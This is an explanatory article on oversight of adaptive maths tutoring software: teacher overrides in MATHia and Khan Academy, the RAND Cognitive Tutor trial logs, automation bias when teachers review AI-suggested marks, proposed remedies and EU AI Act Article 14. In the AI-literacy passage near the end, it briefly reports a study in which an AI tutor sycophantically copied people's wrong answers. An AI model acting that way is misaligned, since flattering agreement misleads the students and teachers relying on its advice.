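A check can repeat the unfairness a student is challenging. Suppose a student knows the skill but has a motor disability that makes her get three in ten typed answers wrong. She would pass the short check 56% of the time, compared with 93% for a student who slips one time in ten. More typed questions wouldn't solve this, because she would slip on those too. She needs to answer without a time limit and in another way, such as speaking, pointing, writing on paper or having someone else type.

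It is best to offer "answer another way" to every student, so that nobody has to tell the software or her classmates about a disability to get a fair check. Students with undiagnosed disabilities can then use it too.

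## What happens when teachers override the tutor

Rosa gets a short check only if she asks for one or the software offers it, but her teacher can override the software without waiting for either. In the most detailed study of such overrides, the students whom teachers moved on did worse than their classmates. This happened even though an override looks like the safest remedy, since the teacher knows the student and the software has only a list of her answers.

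### What teachers can change

A teacher may want to reorder topics, move a student on, hold a student back, switch off a feature or change a mark. Few products make all of these equally easy.

MATHia is a maths program from the American company Carnegie Learning. According to the company's *How do I change a students placement in MATHia?*, a teacher moves a student on by unlocking the right module, picking a new unit and workspace, and making sure the student has logged out before applying the change. The company advises against this unless it is absolutely necessary or the student is about to disengage completely, because it breaks the planned progression. Carnegie Learning's *The Class Details Page in Teacher’s Toolkit (2024-2025)* adds that teachers can restart or skip a problem and lock or unlock a module. The steps on these two pages don't include giving a reason, and the listed controls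 don't include re-marking an answer. If the program rejected a correct answer, a teacher using these controls could let the student skip the problem but couldn't correct the record.

Khan Academy, a non-profit learning site, uses a test to recommend a level for each student in each area of the course. By default, teachers review the recommendations one at a time, but they can also accept all of them for the whole class with a single button. Khan Academy's *How do I review, assign, and edit my students' Learning Path placements?* warns that this button has no confirmation step. Afterwards, a teacher can immediately move a student to a different level, but can't remove the placement or edit its content.

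When students take the test again, the software makes new recommendations, and any the teacher approves replace the old placements. So a teacher who moved a student up in October, then accepted every recommendation after the next test, could undo her own decision without noticing.

### How often teachers moved students on

MATHia's predecessor was the Cognitive Tutor. Its algebra course, Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, combined textbooks with software that held students on a section until they had mastered its skills. The RAND Corporation tested the course in a randomised trial from 2007 to 2010, in 73 high schools and 74 middle schools across seven states. Each school took part for two years, with new students in the second. High schools that used the course did no better than the comparison schools in the first year (an effect of -0.10 standard deviations, give or take 0.2). In the second year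 they did 0.22 standard deviations better, again give or take about 0.2. The Institute of Education Sciences, which funded the trial, equates an effect of about 0.2 with moving a student from the 50th to the 58th percentile.

The trial measured whether the course worked but not how teachers used it. To find out, Israni, Pane and Sales (2018) examined the software's logs for 4,460 students at 18 of the high schools that used the course, in *Mastery Learning in Practice*. They chose schools whose logs covered at least 80% of students in both years. A student's work on a section could end in four ways.

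| How the section ended | Year 1 (133,813 sections) | Year 2 (98,805 sections) |
|---|---|---|
| The student mastered it | 84.7% | 80.8% |
| The software moved the student on after the problems ran out | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| A teacher moved the student | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| The student stopped using the software | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The software moved students on without mastery about 16 times as often as teachers did in the first year and 7 times as often in the second. Teachers' moves were unevenly spread. In Texas they ended 3% of sections in the first year and 14% in the second, when the state accounted for 1,215 of the 2,042 moves.

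Schools could also depart from the standard course by asking the company for a customised curriculum, with topics added, dropped or reordered to match state tests. The table doesn't include these changes. In the second year, Texas schools switched almost entirely to customised curricula, and some schools in Michigan and Kentucky also adopted them. Students in these schools often skipped a unit or worked on it early even though no individual teacher had moved them.

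### Why they did it

The logs record that a teacher moved a student but not why. Israni and colleagues tested three possible motives: helping students who had fallen behind catch up, moving students past easy sections to something more useful, and covering particular topics before a state exam. They inferred the motives from when the moves happened, where the students went and what their classmates were doing.

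Teachers seem to have moved students for different reasons in different places. In about 40% of moves, at least three quarters of the class had already finished the section, which suggests that the teacher was helping a student catch up. In Texas in the second year, teachers often moved many students out of the same section on the same day. In Michigan that year, almost every student who started certain sections was moved out of them, which suggests that teachers disliked those sections. Moves were more common in the second half of the school year, when exams were closer. The most common destination was the next unit, which accounted for 52% of moves in the first year and 24% in the second. Teachers rarely sent students back to earlier units (2% and 8%).

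The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in moves came from each level. Differences between schools accounted for 30% in the first year and 43% in the second, differences between states for about 20%, and differences between individual students for 3% in the first year and 1% in the second. So a move that looks like a judgement about one child was usually closer to a school policy, and a parent who wants to know why the teacher moved a child on may need to ask the head of department.

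### How the moved students did

Israni and colleagues estimated the effect of a move by comparing students in the same classroom, so that differences between teachers and schools wouldn't distort the result. They also adjusted for start-of-year test scores, race, sex, grade, special education or gifted status, English as a second language, and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches.

Students whom a teacher had moved at least once scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final test, give or take 0.06. That difference would take an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 44th, and it is about three quarters as large as the gain the whole course produced in its good year.

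This comparison could mislead if teachers moved students who were going to do badly anyway, for reasons the adjustments missed. A student who is often absent, for example, will fall behind, get moved on and do badly on the test, even if the move does no harm. Israni and colleagues asked how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to explain the result. If it mattered as much as the starting test score, their best predictor, the margin would widen to 0.14 either way, putting the effect between -0.29 and -0.01. If it mattered only as much as the next best predictors, the margin would be 0.07. The result is fairly robust by this standard, though a hidden difference somewhat more important than the starting score could account for the whole effect.

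Two other features of the data suggest that the harm was smaller than 0.15. First, the gap in scores did not clearly grow with the number of moves, as it should if each move did harm. Students moved once scored 0.15 lower, those moved twice 0.16 lower, and those moved four or more times 0.14 lower. But few students were moved more than twice, so the last figure has a margin of error of 0.17 and doesn't prove much. Second, the typical student worked on about 40 sections in a year, and leaving one early seems unlikely to remove most of the benefit of the whole course. However, teachers usually moved students to a different unit, so a single move could skip several sections.

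The effect varied a lot between classrooms, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If classroom effects follow a bell curve around -0.15, moving a student on helped in about one classroom in five and had an effect of -0.30 or worse in another one in five. Israni and colleagues suggest that the variation may come from differences in when and how teachers used the tool. The logs don't record teachers' reasons, so they can't show what teachers were doing in the classrooms where it helped.

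Another limitation is that the method has no comparison group in a class where the teacher moved every student at least once. The estimate therefore applies mainly to moving some students and not others, and provides very little evidence about moving a whole class to a new topic before an exam.

### A better year with more departures

The course worked only in the second year, when teachers moved students more than twice as often and customised curricula spread. Students also used the software less that year, with the median falling from 33 hours to 24. This suggests that departing from the software's plan did not do harm.

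The trial randomly assigned schools to use the course, so it is good evidence that the whole package, including teachers' departures from the tutor, helped in the second year. But it didn't randomly assign the departures, and a lot else changed between the years. Teachers had a year's experience, the students were new, and schools had had time to fit the software to their own courses. Any of these changes could have raised scores even if individual departures were still doing harm.

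In a simple plot of Israni and colleagues' log data, students who were moved more often tended to gain more over the year. Within a classroom, however, the moved students did worse. Both can be true if teachers moved students more often in classes that were doing well for other reasons.

A separate analysis by two of the same researchers seems at first to support moving students on. In *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Sales and Pane (2017) asked whether the course worked less well for students who often failed to master sections and were moved on by the software. Students in the comparison schools never used the software, so Sales and Pane used their starting scores and backgrounds to predict how often they would have mastered its sections. They then compared students in the two sets of schools who had similar predicted mastery. This method is called principal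 stratification.

The course appeared to benefit students more if they mastered fewer sections. The benefit was 0.083 standard deviations larger for a student at the 25th percentile of predicted mastery than for one at the 75th. The 95% interval ran from 0.212 in favour of the weaker student to 0.045 in favour of the stronger, so the difference may be zero.

This finding is reassuring about the automatic rule, but it doesn't cover teachers' moves, because Sales and Pane left out every section that a teacher had ended. Their method also shows which students benefited but not why. Students who mastered fewer sections had started the year weaker, and the course may help weaker students more. A teacher could also move a student on after two problems, whereas the software did so only after the student had tried every problem it had for that section.

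Sales and Pane got a similar pair of results for hints. In *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology*, they matched students who often asked for hints with similar students who didn't, and the frequent users scored lower. Using principal stratification, they also estimated a 0.75 probability that students who asked for more hints gained more from the course. They point out that both results can be right, because asking for hints may lower a student's score somewhat while the rest of the course helps that student more than it helps others. Neither result alone would give a school good evidence for switching hints off or telling students to ask for more.

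Teachers who reordered the course for a whole school probably did no great harm and perhaps some good, though the evidence for this is very weak because it comes from comparing two years that differed in many ways. Pulling one student out of an unfinished section seems often to have been a mistake, though probably a smaller one than the figure of 0.15 suggests.

### Newer software

The trial used software that is now more than fifteen years old. Carnegie Learning's newer interface gives teachers much more control from the start. They choose, organise and assign the workspaces themselves, according to the company's *MATHia Workspaces in Clear Learning Center*. Teachers who set the order have less of a default to override, so the trial's result about departures from the default may not apply to the newer interface.

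There seems to be no direct replication on current software, and no trial that randomly assigns teachers' overrides. The closest recent work studies the software's settings. The randomised ALEKS experiment by Matayoshi and colleagues provides newer and much stronger evidence on moving students on early. It found a small loss, which is another reason to doubt that one early move causes a loss of 0.15. But students who met its lower threshold had still shown some mastery, while a student whom a teacher moves on may have shown none.

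Lim, Pei and colleagues, in *When the Finish Line Moves*, studied a feature that teachers can switch on or off in ASSISTments, the American maths platform. When it is on, a student who gets a question wrong immediately gets a similar one. The researchers used logs from 2023 to 2025 to compare students who saw the extra question with students on the same problem sets whose teachers hadn't switched the feature on.

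Students who saw the extra question scored about 3 points out of 100 higher on the next problem, even when the researchers counted skipped problems as zero. But a typical student's chance of finishing the assignment fell from about 87% to 85%. In a larger set of more than 4 million assignment records, completion was still lower after the researchers allowed for the extra length. The researchers suggest that students get discouraged when the end of an assignment moves further away. Weaker students gained more on the next problem, but their completion rate also dropped more.

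Teachers who use the feature may differ from those who don't, so these are associations too. They do show why a teacher who looks at scores would leave the feature on and one who looks at unfinished homework would switch it off.

### Which overrides need a reason

*Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026) argues that schools should decide how much control people have separately for each activity and decision, rather than once for a whole system. For overrides, this means asking what happens if the teacher is wrong and whether anyone will find out.

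When a teacher mistakenly moves a student ahead, the error is hard to detect. The software may stop asking the student about the skipped topic, so no new evidence appears until a later topic depends on it. When a teacher mistakenly holds a student back, evidence accumulates every day, but nobody looks at it because the teacher has already made the decision. A goal set in September can therefore still be holding the student back in March. Overrides that move a student ahead need a later check, and those that hold a student back need an end date.

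| Override | What the teacher does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Skip or restart one problem | One click | Nothing more |
| Correct a practice mark | One click | The software updates the estimate, and the school reports repeated faults to the provider |
| Correct a mark that counts towards a grade | Gives a reason | The old mark stays on record beside the new one |
| Move one student on | One click, then a reason | The software checks the skipped topic after two weeks |
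| Hold one student back | Gives a reason | The hold ends after two weeks unless the teacher renews it |
| Reorder or skip topics for a class | Confirms a list of what the class will miss, and gives one reason | The missed topics come back later in the course |
| Switch a feature on or off for a class | One click | The setting lapses at the end of term unless the teacher renews it |
| Accept all recommendations | Confirms a list of the students whose level will change | Earlier overrides stay in place unless the teacher lifts them |

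Waiting two weeks before the check is a judgement. It gives a student time to forget something she only half knew, and it is usually early enough to repair the gap before much else depends on it. The check can use the same three to five questions a student would get if she challenged the software herself.

Some experimental evidence supports checking again. ASSISTments ran a randomised trial of a feature that automatically retests students on skills they have practised and gives them more practice if they need it. Its paper *Students Retain Math Skill Mastery Through Reassessment and Relearning* reports that students did better on the skills they had been retested on. ASSISTments was testing its own product, and the skills were ones students had already worked through, not ones a teacher had let them skip. Still, a gap left by an override is at least as likely to need rechecking.

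The reason matters because it determines what should happen next. Four options would cover most moves:

- **She already knows it.** The check in two weeks is enough, and if she fails it, she goes back to the topic.
- **She is stuck.** She needs teaching before any check, because testing her again on something nobody has explained differently will produce the same result. The software should remind the teacher to do it.
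- **The class is moving on.** The topic goes on a list for later, since she hasn't learned it and nobody has claimed that she has.
- **The software got it wrong.** The school sends the fault to the provider, and looks for other students it affected.

If Rosa's teacher moves her on to multiplying fractions and picks the last option, the provider learns about the decimals. If the teacher picks the first option instead, the record will show only that Rosa was better at fractions than the software had estimated.

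The school should also ask the provider whether an override changes the learner model or only the student's place in the course. If only Rosa's place changes, the software may still have a low estimate of her skill with fractions, and it could send her back to them as soon as a later topic requires adding fractions.

Students need to hear about overrides too. *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026) notes that students may get frustrated when a system or instructor with full control intervenes in a way they didn't expect. A short message saying who changed the setting and when the change ends would help. Students should be able to contest a teacher's hold the same way they contest the software's, by asking for a check.

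### Whether asking for reasons puts teachers off

One objection is that busy teachers won't override the tutor at all if they have to fill in a form. If so, the rule would do more harm than good, because the software's errors would go uncorrected.

The trial suggests that giving reasons for overrides would take teachers little time. In the second year, teachers in the 18 schools made 2,042 moves, or about 113 per school. At ten seconds per reason, that comes to 19 minutes per school for the year. The actual time would be lower, since a teacher who moves a whole class needs to give only one reason. Schools where overriding is easier will have more moves, but even ten times as many would take a school just over three hours a year.

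Time isn't the only deterrent. A teacher may also worry that a manager will count her overrides and hold them against her. Teachers who resent a compulsory box will pick the first option every time, and their records will be worse than none because they will look like evidence. A written promise from the school not to use the records in staff appraisal would help, if the school kept it.

The override should take effect at once, and the software should ask for the reason afterwards, with "no reason given" as an option. The follow-up check should run whether or not the teacher gives a reason, so the student is protected even when the teacher is in a hurry. If a school can have only the check or the reason, it should choose the check, because it tests whether the override was right. The exception is a change to a grade or course placement, which a teacher would expect to explain anyway, and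 the family may need the explanation for an appeal.

Accepting the software's choice should take at least as much effort as rejecting it. If a teacher can accept thirty recommendations with one unconfirmed click but must change levels one student at a time, the product nudges her towards the software's choices before she has looked at anyone's work. (The next section covers other reasons teachers fail to correct a machine.) The software's moves should get the same follow-up as the teacher's. In the second year of the trial, the software moved students on without mastery 14,477 times, and those students also needed a later check.

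Families in Europe and the UK can usually ask to see whatever teachers record about a student, since it is her personal data. This is another reason fixed options are safer than a free-text box. "Missed two weeks" is enough to explain a move, so the record doesn't need to name her illness.

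## Why reviewers miss the machine's errors

Besides making harmful overrides, teachers can fail to override wrong decisions. The best experiment on this was about marks, so applying its results to tutoring takes some care.

### A mark of 5 that should have been 8

In a preregistered study, *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers across Greece to check one mark each. Every teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and a list that labelled each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect, so they could work out the fair mark by counting the correct parts.

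For about half the teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers had set the 5 themselves, but they told each teacher, at random, that it came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then marked the exercise, and the researchers measured the gap between that mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

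| Suggested mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | -0.11 (-0.63 to 0.41) |

The paper's headline result is a 22% larger gap for harsh marks under the AI label, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or 14%. Either way, the label lowered the student's mark by two or three tenths on one exercise, which is small unless the same software underrates the same student all year.

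For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. The interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but when the researchers analysed both cases together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

The errors that remained under the colleague's label are more worrying than the difference between labels. Teachers had the right answer more or less printed in front of them, but they left nearly half of the harsh error in place and almost two thirds of the lenient one. No group marked the exercise without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of this was due to the suggested 5. Some teachers may think a 2 is too discouraging to give anyone.

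Goulas and colleagues explain the AI effect by how teachers saw the grader. Megalokonomou said in Monash University's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." After marking, teachers rated the source of the 5 on several qualities, including ability and responsibility (roughly, whether it was accountable for its decisions). Perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. The two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.

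This explanation is less certain than the main result. Teachers gave the ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying the marks they had just chosen. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both cases, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label made the grader look more competent.

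The label had a clear effect on teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who felt confident with technology, and little or no effect on the rest. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these differences between groups are uncertain. Still, a school has no reason to assume that its most enthusiastic AI user is its best reviewer. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade, rating their willingness at -1.03 on a scale from -5 to +5.

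### From a survey to a tutoring system

The Greek teachers responded to a short made-up case in an online survey. No real grade depended on their answers, and they didn't know the student. In a classroom, the teacher may remember that the student explained the topic well a few days earlier, and the student may complain. But classroom teachers are often tired and in a hurry, and they don't get a list of which answers are right. Real oversight could therefore be better or worse than the experiment suggests.

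In tutoring, a low estimate that holds a student back is most like a harsh mark, and a high estimate that moves her on too soon is most like a lenient one. If the Greek result carried over, teachers would be slower to correct the software for keeping Rosa on fractions than to correct a colleague who had done the same. No experiment seems to have tested this for tutoring decisions.

Errors in tutoring software are probably harder to catch because the software usually doesn't ask anyone to review its decisions, such as keeping a student on fractions. The Greek experiment asked every teacher to judge a mark, so it doesn't show how often teachers miss an error that nobody has asked them to look at.

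The vignettes do resemble real errors in one respect, which is that strong students tend to be marked too low. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* found that AI marking agreed with human markers on the degree band only 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university. The AI also pulled marks towards the middle and did worst with the strongest and weakest students. A strong student could therefore get a 5 that should have been an 8, as in the vignettes.

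Other systems mark everybody too high or everybody too low, depending on the task. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models with teaching assistants on 56 student projects (one model marked only 50). All seven gave lower marks on average, by 6 to 48 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 marked 41 points lower but ranked the projects in a fairly similar order (a correlation of 0.74). The models didn't get a report on how the projects' code ran, and their rubric was slightly different, which may explain part of the gap. Research covered in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) found the reverse for essays. A school can't know whether its own software marks too high or too low until it compares some of the results with its teachers' marks.

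### A percentage and some red text

A machine's output can also influence a teacher who hasn't been asked to accept it. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same middling Chinese course paper on online education. Each teacher also received a report from an invented AI detector, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. The report put the AI content at either 7% or 87%, and half the reports also showed four rather formulaic sentences in red.

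Teachers who saw a 7% report with no red sentences gave the paper an average of 73 out of 100. Those who saw an 87% report gave it 61 without red sentences and 52 with them. With a pass mark of 60, the 87% report with red sentences would have turned a comfortable pass into a fail. Adding red sentences to the 7% report made no significant difference to the mark.

A teacher who believes that a student didn't write a paper has some reason to mark it down for originality. But ratings for logical structure also fell, from 4.5 to 2.9 out of 7, even though every teacher read the same paper. The contrast between 7% and 87% was deliberately extreme, the study used only one paper, and just 16 of the 214 teachers had used such a tool. A milder or more familiar report might have much less influence.

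In tutoring, this matters most for alerts. Suppose a dashboard shows Rosa in red as "at risk in fractions", and her teacher then looks at her written work to see whether the software is right. If the red label has already lowered the teacher's opinion of the work, the work is no longer independent evidence. Du and colleagues recommend neutral report designs, and a dashboard could easily show "7 of the last 10 answers marked wrong" in black instead.

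### Overriding a machine that was right

Reviewers can also err by trusting the machine too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the usual terms, over-reliance for accepting wrong advice from an AI and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice. In the table, the software recommends that a student keep practicing adding fractions.

| | The teacher goes along with it | The teacher overrides it |
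|---|---|---|
| **The software is right:** she can't add fractions yet | She gets the practice she needs | Under-reliance: she moves on without the skill |
| **The software is wrong:** she can add fractions | Over-reliance: she stays stuck | She moves on, as she should |

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found both errors in the same people. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether tutors' praise for students was effective, meaning specific and linked to effort rather than just "good job". Each person made 20 judgements under each of five conditions. One condition had no AI, and the other four showed GPT-4's verdict, either alone or with written reasons, highlighted words or both. The researchers picked the examples so that the AI was right on 16 of every 20.

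Chen and colleagues report separate error rates for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. The figures below give these rates as mistakes per 20 judgements, and totals may differ slightly because of rounding.

| | Mistakes on the 16 cases the AI got right | Mistakes on the 4 cases the AI got wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no AI | 4.0 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| Tutors, AI verdict | 3.3 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
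| Tutors, AI verdict and written reasons | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Public, no AI | 3.6 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Public, AI verdict | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Public, AI verdict and written reasons | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| AI alone | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The tutors disagreed with about one in five of the AI's correct verdicts, and members of the public with about one in eight. As a result, the tutors did slightly worse overall, though the difference between the groups was only marginally significant when people saw only the verdict. The tutors caught more of the AI's mistakes, but there were only four. If both groups kept disagreeing with correct and incorrect verdicts at the same rates, the tutors would do better overall only with an AI that was right less than 57% of the time.

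In the same data, seeing a verdict cut the tutors' error rate by 4.5 percentage points on cases the AI got right and raised it by 14.4 points on cases it got wrong. At those rates, the AI has to be right more than about 76% of the time for its advice to reduce errors overall. At 80%, the gain was tiny.

Under-reliance does more harm as the software improves. If a program got 190 of 200 course placement recommendations right, reviewers who behaved like these tutors would correct three or four of the ten wrong ones but wrongly change about 39 of the right ones. The number of wrong placements would rise from 10 to about 46.

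Real reviewers should do much better than that, because they would know the students and could look at their work, whereas people in this study spent about six seconds on each verdict. Judging praise is also partly a matter of opinion, and some of the tutors' "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements with the answer key. The "experienced" tutors had an average age of 22, so the study provides little evidence about teachers with twenty years in the classroom. But the arithmetic is still a reason for schools not to treat the number of overrides as proof that their oversight works. In the algebra trial, the students whom teachers had moved on did worse than their classmates, which may be an example of under-reliance.

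The table also has a limitation common in this research. Tutors working without AI were also wrong on more than half of the four cases the AI got wrong, so many of the mistakes that Chen and colleagues count as over-reliance would have happened anyway. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) describes a better design, in which people decide, see the AI's advice and then decide again, so researchers can tell who changed their minds and who already agreed with the AI.

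### What happens in real use

Studies of AI marking in real courses are less controlled, but they show which errors people notice without a researcher prompting them. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington State who tried an AI grading tool in 33 classrooms, mostly in high schools. Students handed in 936 pieces of work, and the software marked 92% of the work in the typical classroom.

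The teachers liked the written comments but distrusted the scores. One found that the tool had marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on a test worth 10 points. Another noticed that it took off points for things that weren't in the rubric, and a third heard from students who couldn't understand why glowing comments came with a low score. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), a fuller report on the same pilot, reports that teachers used the AI for a first pass and decided the final grades themselves.

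All of these errors are visible at a glance. A plausible 5 with plausible comments, on work that deserved an 8, would have been harder to notice. Nobody re-marked a sample of the work, so the pilot can't show how many such marks the teachers missed. The teachers were also paid volunteers in one region, who attended weekly meetings about the tool and probably checked more carefully than most people would.

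Students often want a person to check AI grading. One science teacher in the pilot asked her class whether AI could grade all their work, and everyone said no because they wanted her to see "their jokes and emotions", though she thought the AI's feedback was better than hers. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), some students were happy with an AI grader for practice but wanted a human to confirm any grade that counted. According to Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when asked whether academics should be able to use AI in marking.

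Students who have experienced AI marking can be more positive. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a class of 24 was invited to rate AI-assisted grading on fairness, trust and other qualities, and the average ratings were 4.0 to 4.2 out of 5. Nobody asked for a regrade on any of the four assessments. That may be because the marks were accurate. On one test, they differed from the staff's by an average of about 4 points in 100. But students also have little reason to query a mark that is too high.

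Students' objections could catch some of the errors teachers miss. A student who gets a harsh mark, or whom the tutor keeps on fractions too long, has a motive to object, and the AI label made teachers most passive about harsh marks. Hardly anyone objects to a lenient mark or to moving on too soon, so those errors need a check that doesn't depend on complaints.

UK universities and colleges encountered this problem in a pilot run by Jisc, which provides digital services to them. The pilot required human oversight wherever AI marked work or gave feedback. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes "unintentional steering", in which the AI's feedback influences markers who are supposed to be reviewing it. At worst, according to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), the marker glances at the work and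 the feedback and clicks "next".

Jisc doesn't put this down to laziness. Institutions adopt these tools to save work, and a marker who reviews everything properly saves none. That is a good reason to doubt any plan that promises both careful review and large time savings. The pilot only reported observations, though, and didn't measure how far markers' judgements shifted towards the AI's.

Two planned trials could provide better evidence. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to give about 1,500 teachers either no AI mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a short explanation. Some of the AI marks would be deliberately wrong. The group without an AI mark would provide the comparison that the Greek experiment lacked. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) planned to have 3,000 teachers mark a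 real script, some with an assistant designed to be systematically harsh. Both trials were due to end by July 2026, but their registry entries list no results.

### Remedies

Most of the remedies that people recommend to schools have no trial behind them in which teachers check a machine's decisions.

| Remedy | Trial in education? | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the machine's answer | None known | Reduced over-reliance in other settings, but people disliked it |
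| Explanations | Yes, one small study with tutors | More agreement with the AI, right or wrong, and no gain in accuracy |
| Warnings that the AI can be wrong | None known | Indirect, and not encouraging |
| General AI-literacy lessons | Yes, with students; none known with teachers as reviewers | Short-term changes in how students use chatbots |
| Practice on known errors | None known | Untested |

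**Deciding first**, before seeing the AI's suggestion, has the best evidence from outside education. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To trust or to think*, tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that asked for their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a school that introduces one should expect complaints.

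Drawing on its pilot, Jisc also suggests that markers make notes on the work before they see the AI's feedback, and its *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* says that parallel marking helped to keep humans involved. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) proposes a related role for the AI as a "second grader" that flags inconsistencies for review. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), a randomised experiment on a university course, teaching assistants got an AI draft of the feedback only after they had finished grading. This order keeps the draft from influencing the grade, but the experiment tested only the drafts, so it doesn't show how much the order helps.

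To have the teacher decide first, a tutoring system could list Rosa's last ten answers, ask the teacher whether she can add fractions, and show the software's estimate only after the teacher has replied. No teacher could do this for 60 exercises a day per student, but it is realistic for a course placement or for a student who has been stuck for weeks. Teachers may then stick too firmly to their first opinion. *Do Students Rely on AI?* notes that people who are confident in their first decision rely more on themselves. When the teacher and the software disagree, someone should look for more evidence before accepting either view.

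Neither written reasons nor highlighting the relevant words significantly improved accuracy for Chen and colleagues' participants, and both took longer. Written reasons made participants more likely to accept the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong, while highlighting made no significant difference to either kind of error. Tutors spent about 10 seconds on a verdict with written reasons and 6 on one without. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), summarising earlier research, also reports that explanations alone don't reduce over-reliance.

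Reviewers seem to do better when they have something they can check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which explanations raised trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike, while clickable sources helped people accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. In tutoring, the student's own answers serve as the source, so the teacher's screen should list them beside the expected answers, as Rosa's notice does.

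Warnings that the AI can make mistakes are easy to add, and many products carry one. They probably don't do much, because the Greek teachers were already sceptical of AI marking and still left the harsh marks largely in place. Megalokonomou says that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, though her experiment didn't test a warning. A strong enough warning might make reviewers reject more of the AI's correct decisions as well as its errors. In *Framing an AI with Values*, people who had read about values that an AI might hold relied on it less when writing, but lower reliance is an improvement only if the advice they drop is bad.

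**General AI-literacy lessons** have been tested in education, but on learners rather than reviewers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a chatbot for science problems, at least in the short term. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested an intervention on AI literacy and prompting. The AI copied people's wrong answers less directly, which improved its advice, but their mistakes still spread into its replies and made the final results worse.

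Neither study shows that a teacher who takes such a course will spot a wrong mark or a wrong estimate. If anything, the Greek results suggest the opposite, since the teachers who felt most comfortable with technology deferred more to harsh AI marks. But a teacher can feel comfortable with technology without having learned how a particular system fails.

**Practice on known errors** aims to teach that. Reviewers would work through real cases from their own software, including some where its answer is known to be wrong, and then find out which errors they missed. The Monash team is developing a programme to train teachers to oversee AI, and Megalokonomou says it has to show them how and when their judgement is likely to be wrong. This kind of practice is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested it on teachers yet.

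The practice cases need to include plenty where the software is right. A well-known paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), *Algorithm aversion*, found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than they do. A training session made up only of errors could therefore produce reviewers who override everything. For a tutoring system, the set might include a student whose decimals the program rejects, one whose brother used the account, and a larger number who really do need more practice. (A similar set of cases can be used to test a school's reviewers, which a later section covers.)

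All five remedies are designed for a reviewer who must choose between the software's view and their own. In tutoring, the reviewer can often give the student the short check described earlier instead, which should be far more accurate than the tutors in Chen's study were by judgement alone. But a teacher who orders a check only after suspecting an error will still miss the errors that look plausible, which is another reason for the software to offer the check unprompted.

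## Organising oversight that a teacher can carry out

Even a teacher who would recognise every error needs time to look at the work, information to judge it by, and permission to change what the software has done. EU law sets out roughly what a school has to provide when it uses a high-risk system. Most tutoring decisions fall outside that category under the Commission's draft interpretation, and the duties don't start until December 2027, but the duties are a decent specification for any tutoring system.

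### What counts as meaningful oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with how the provider builds the system. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it misbehaves
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
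- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

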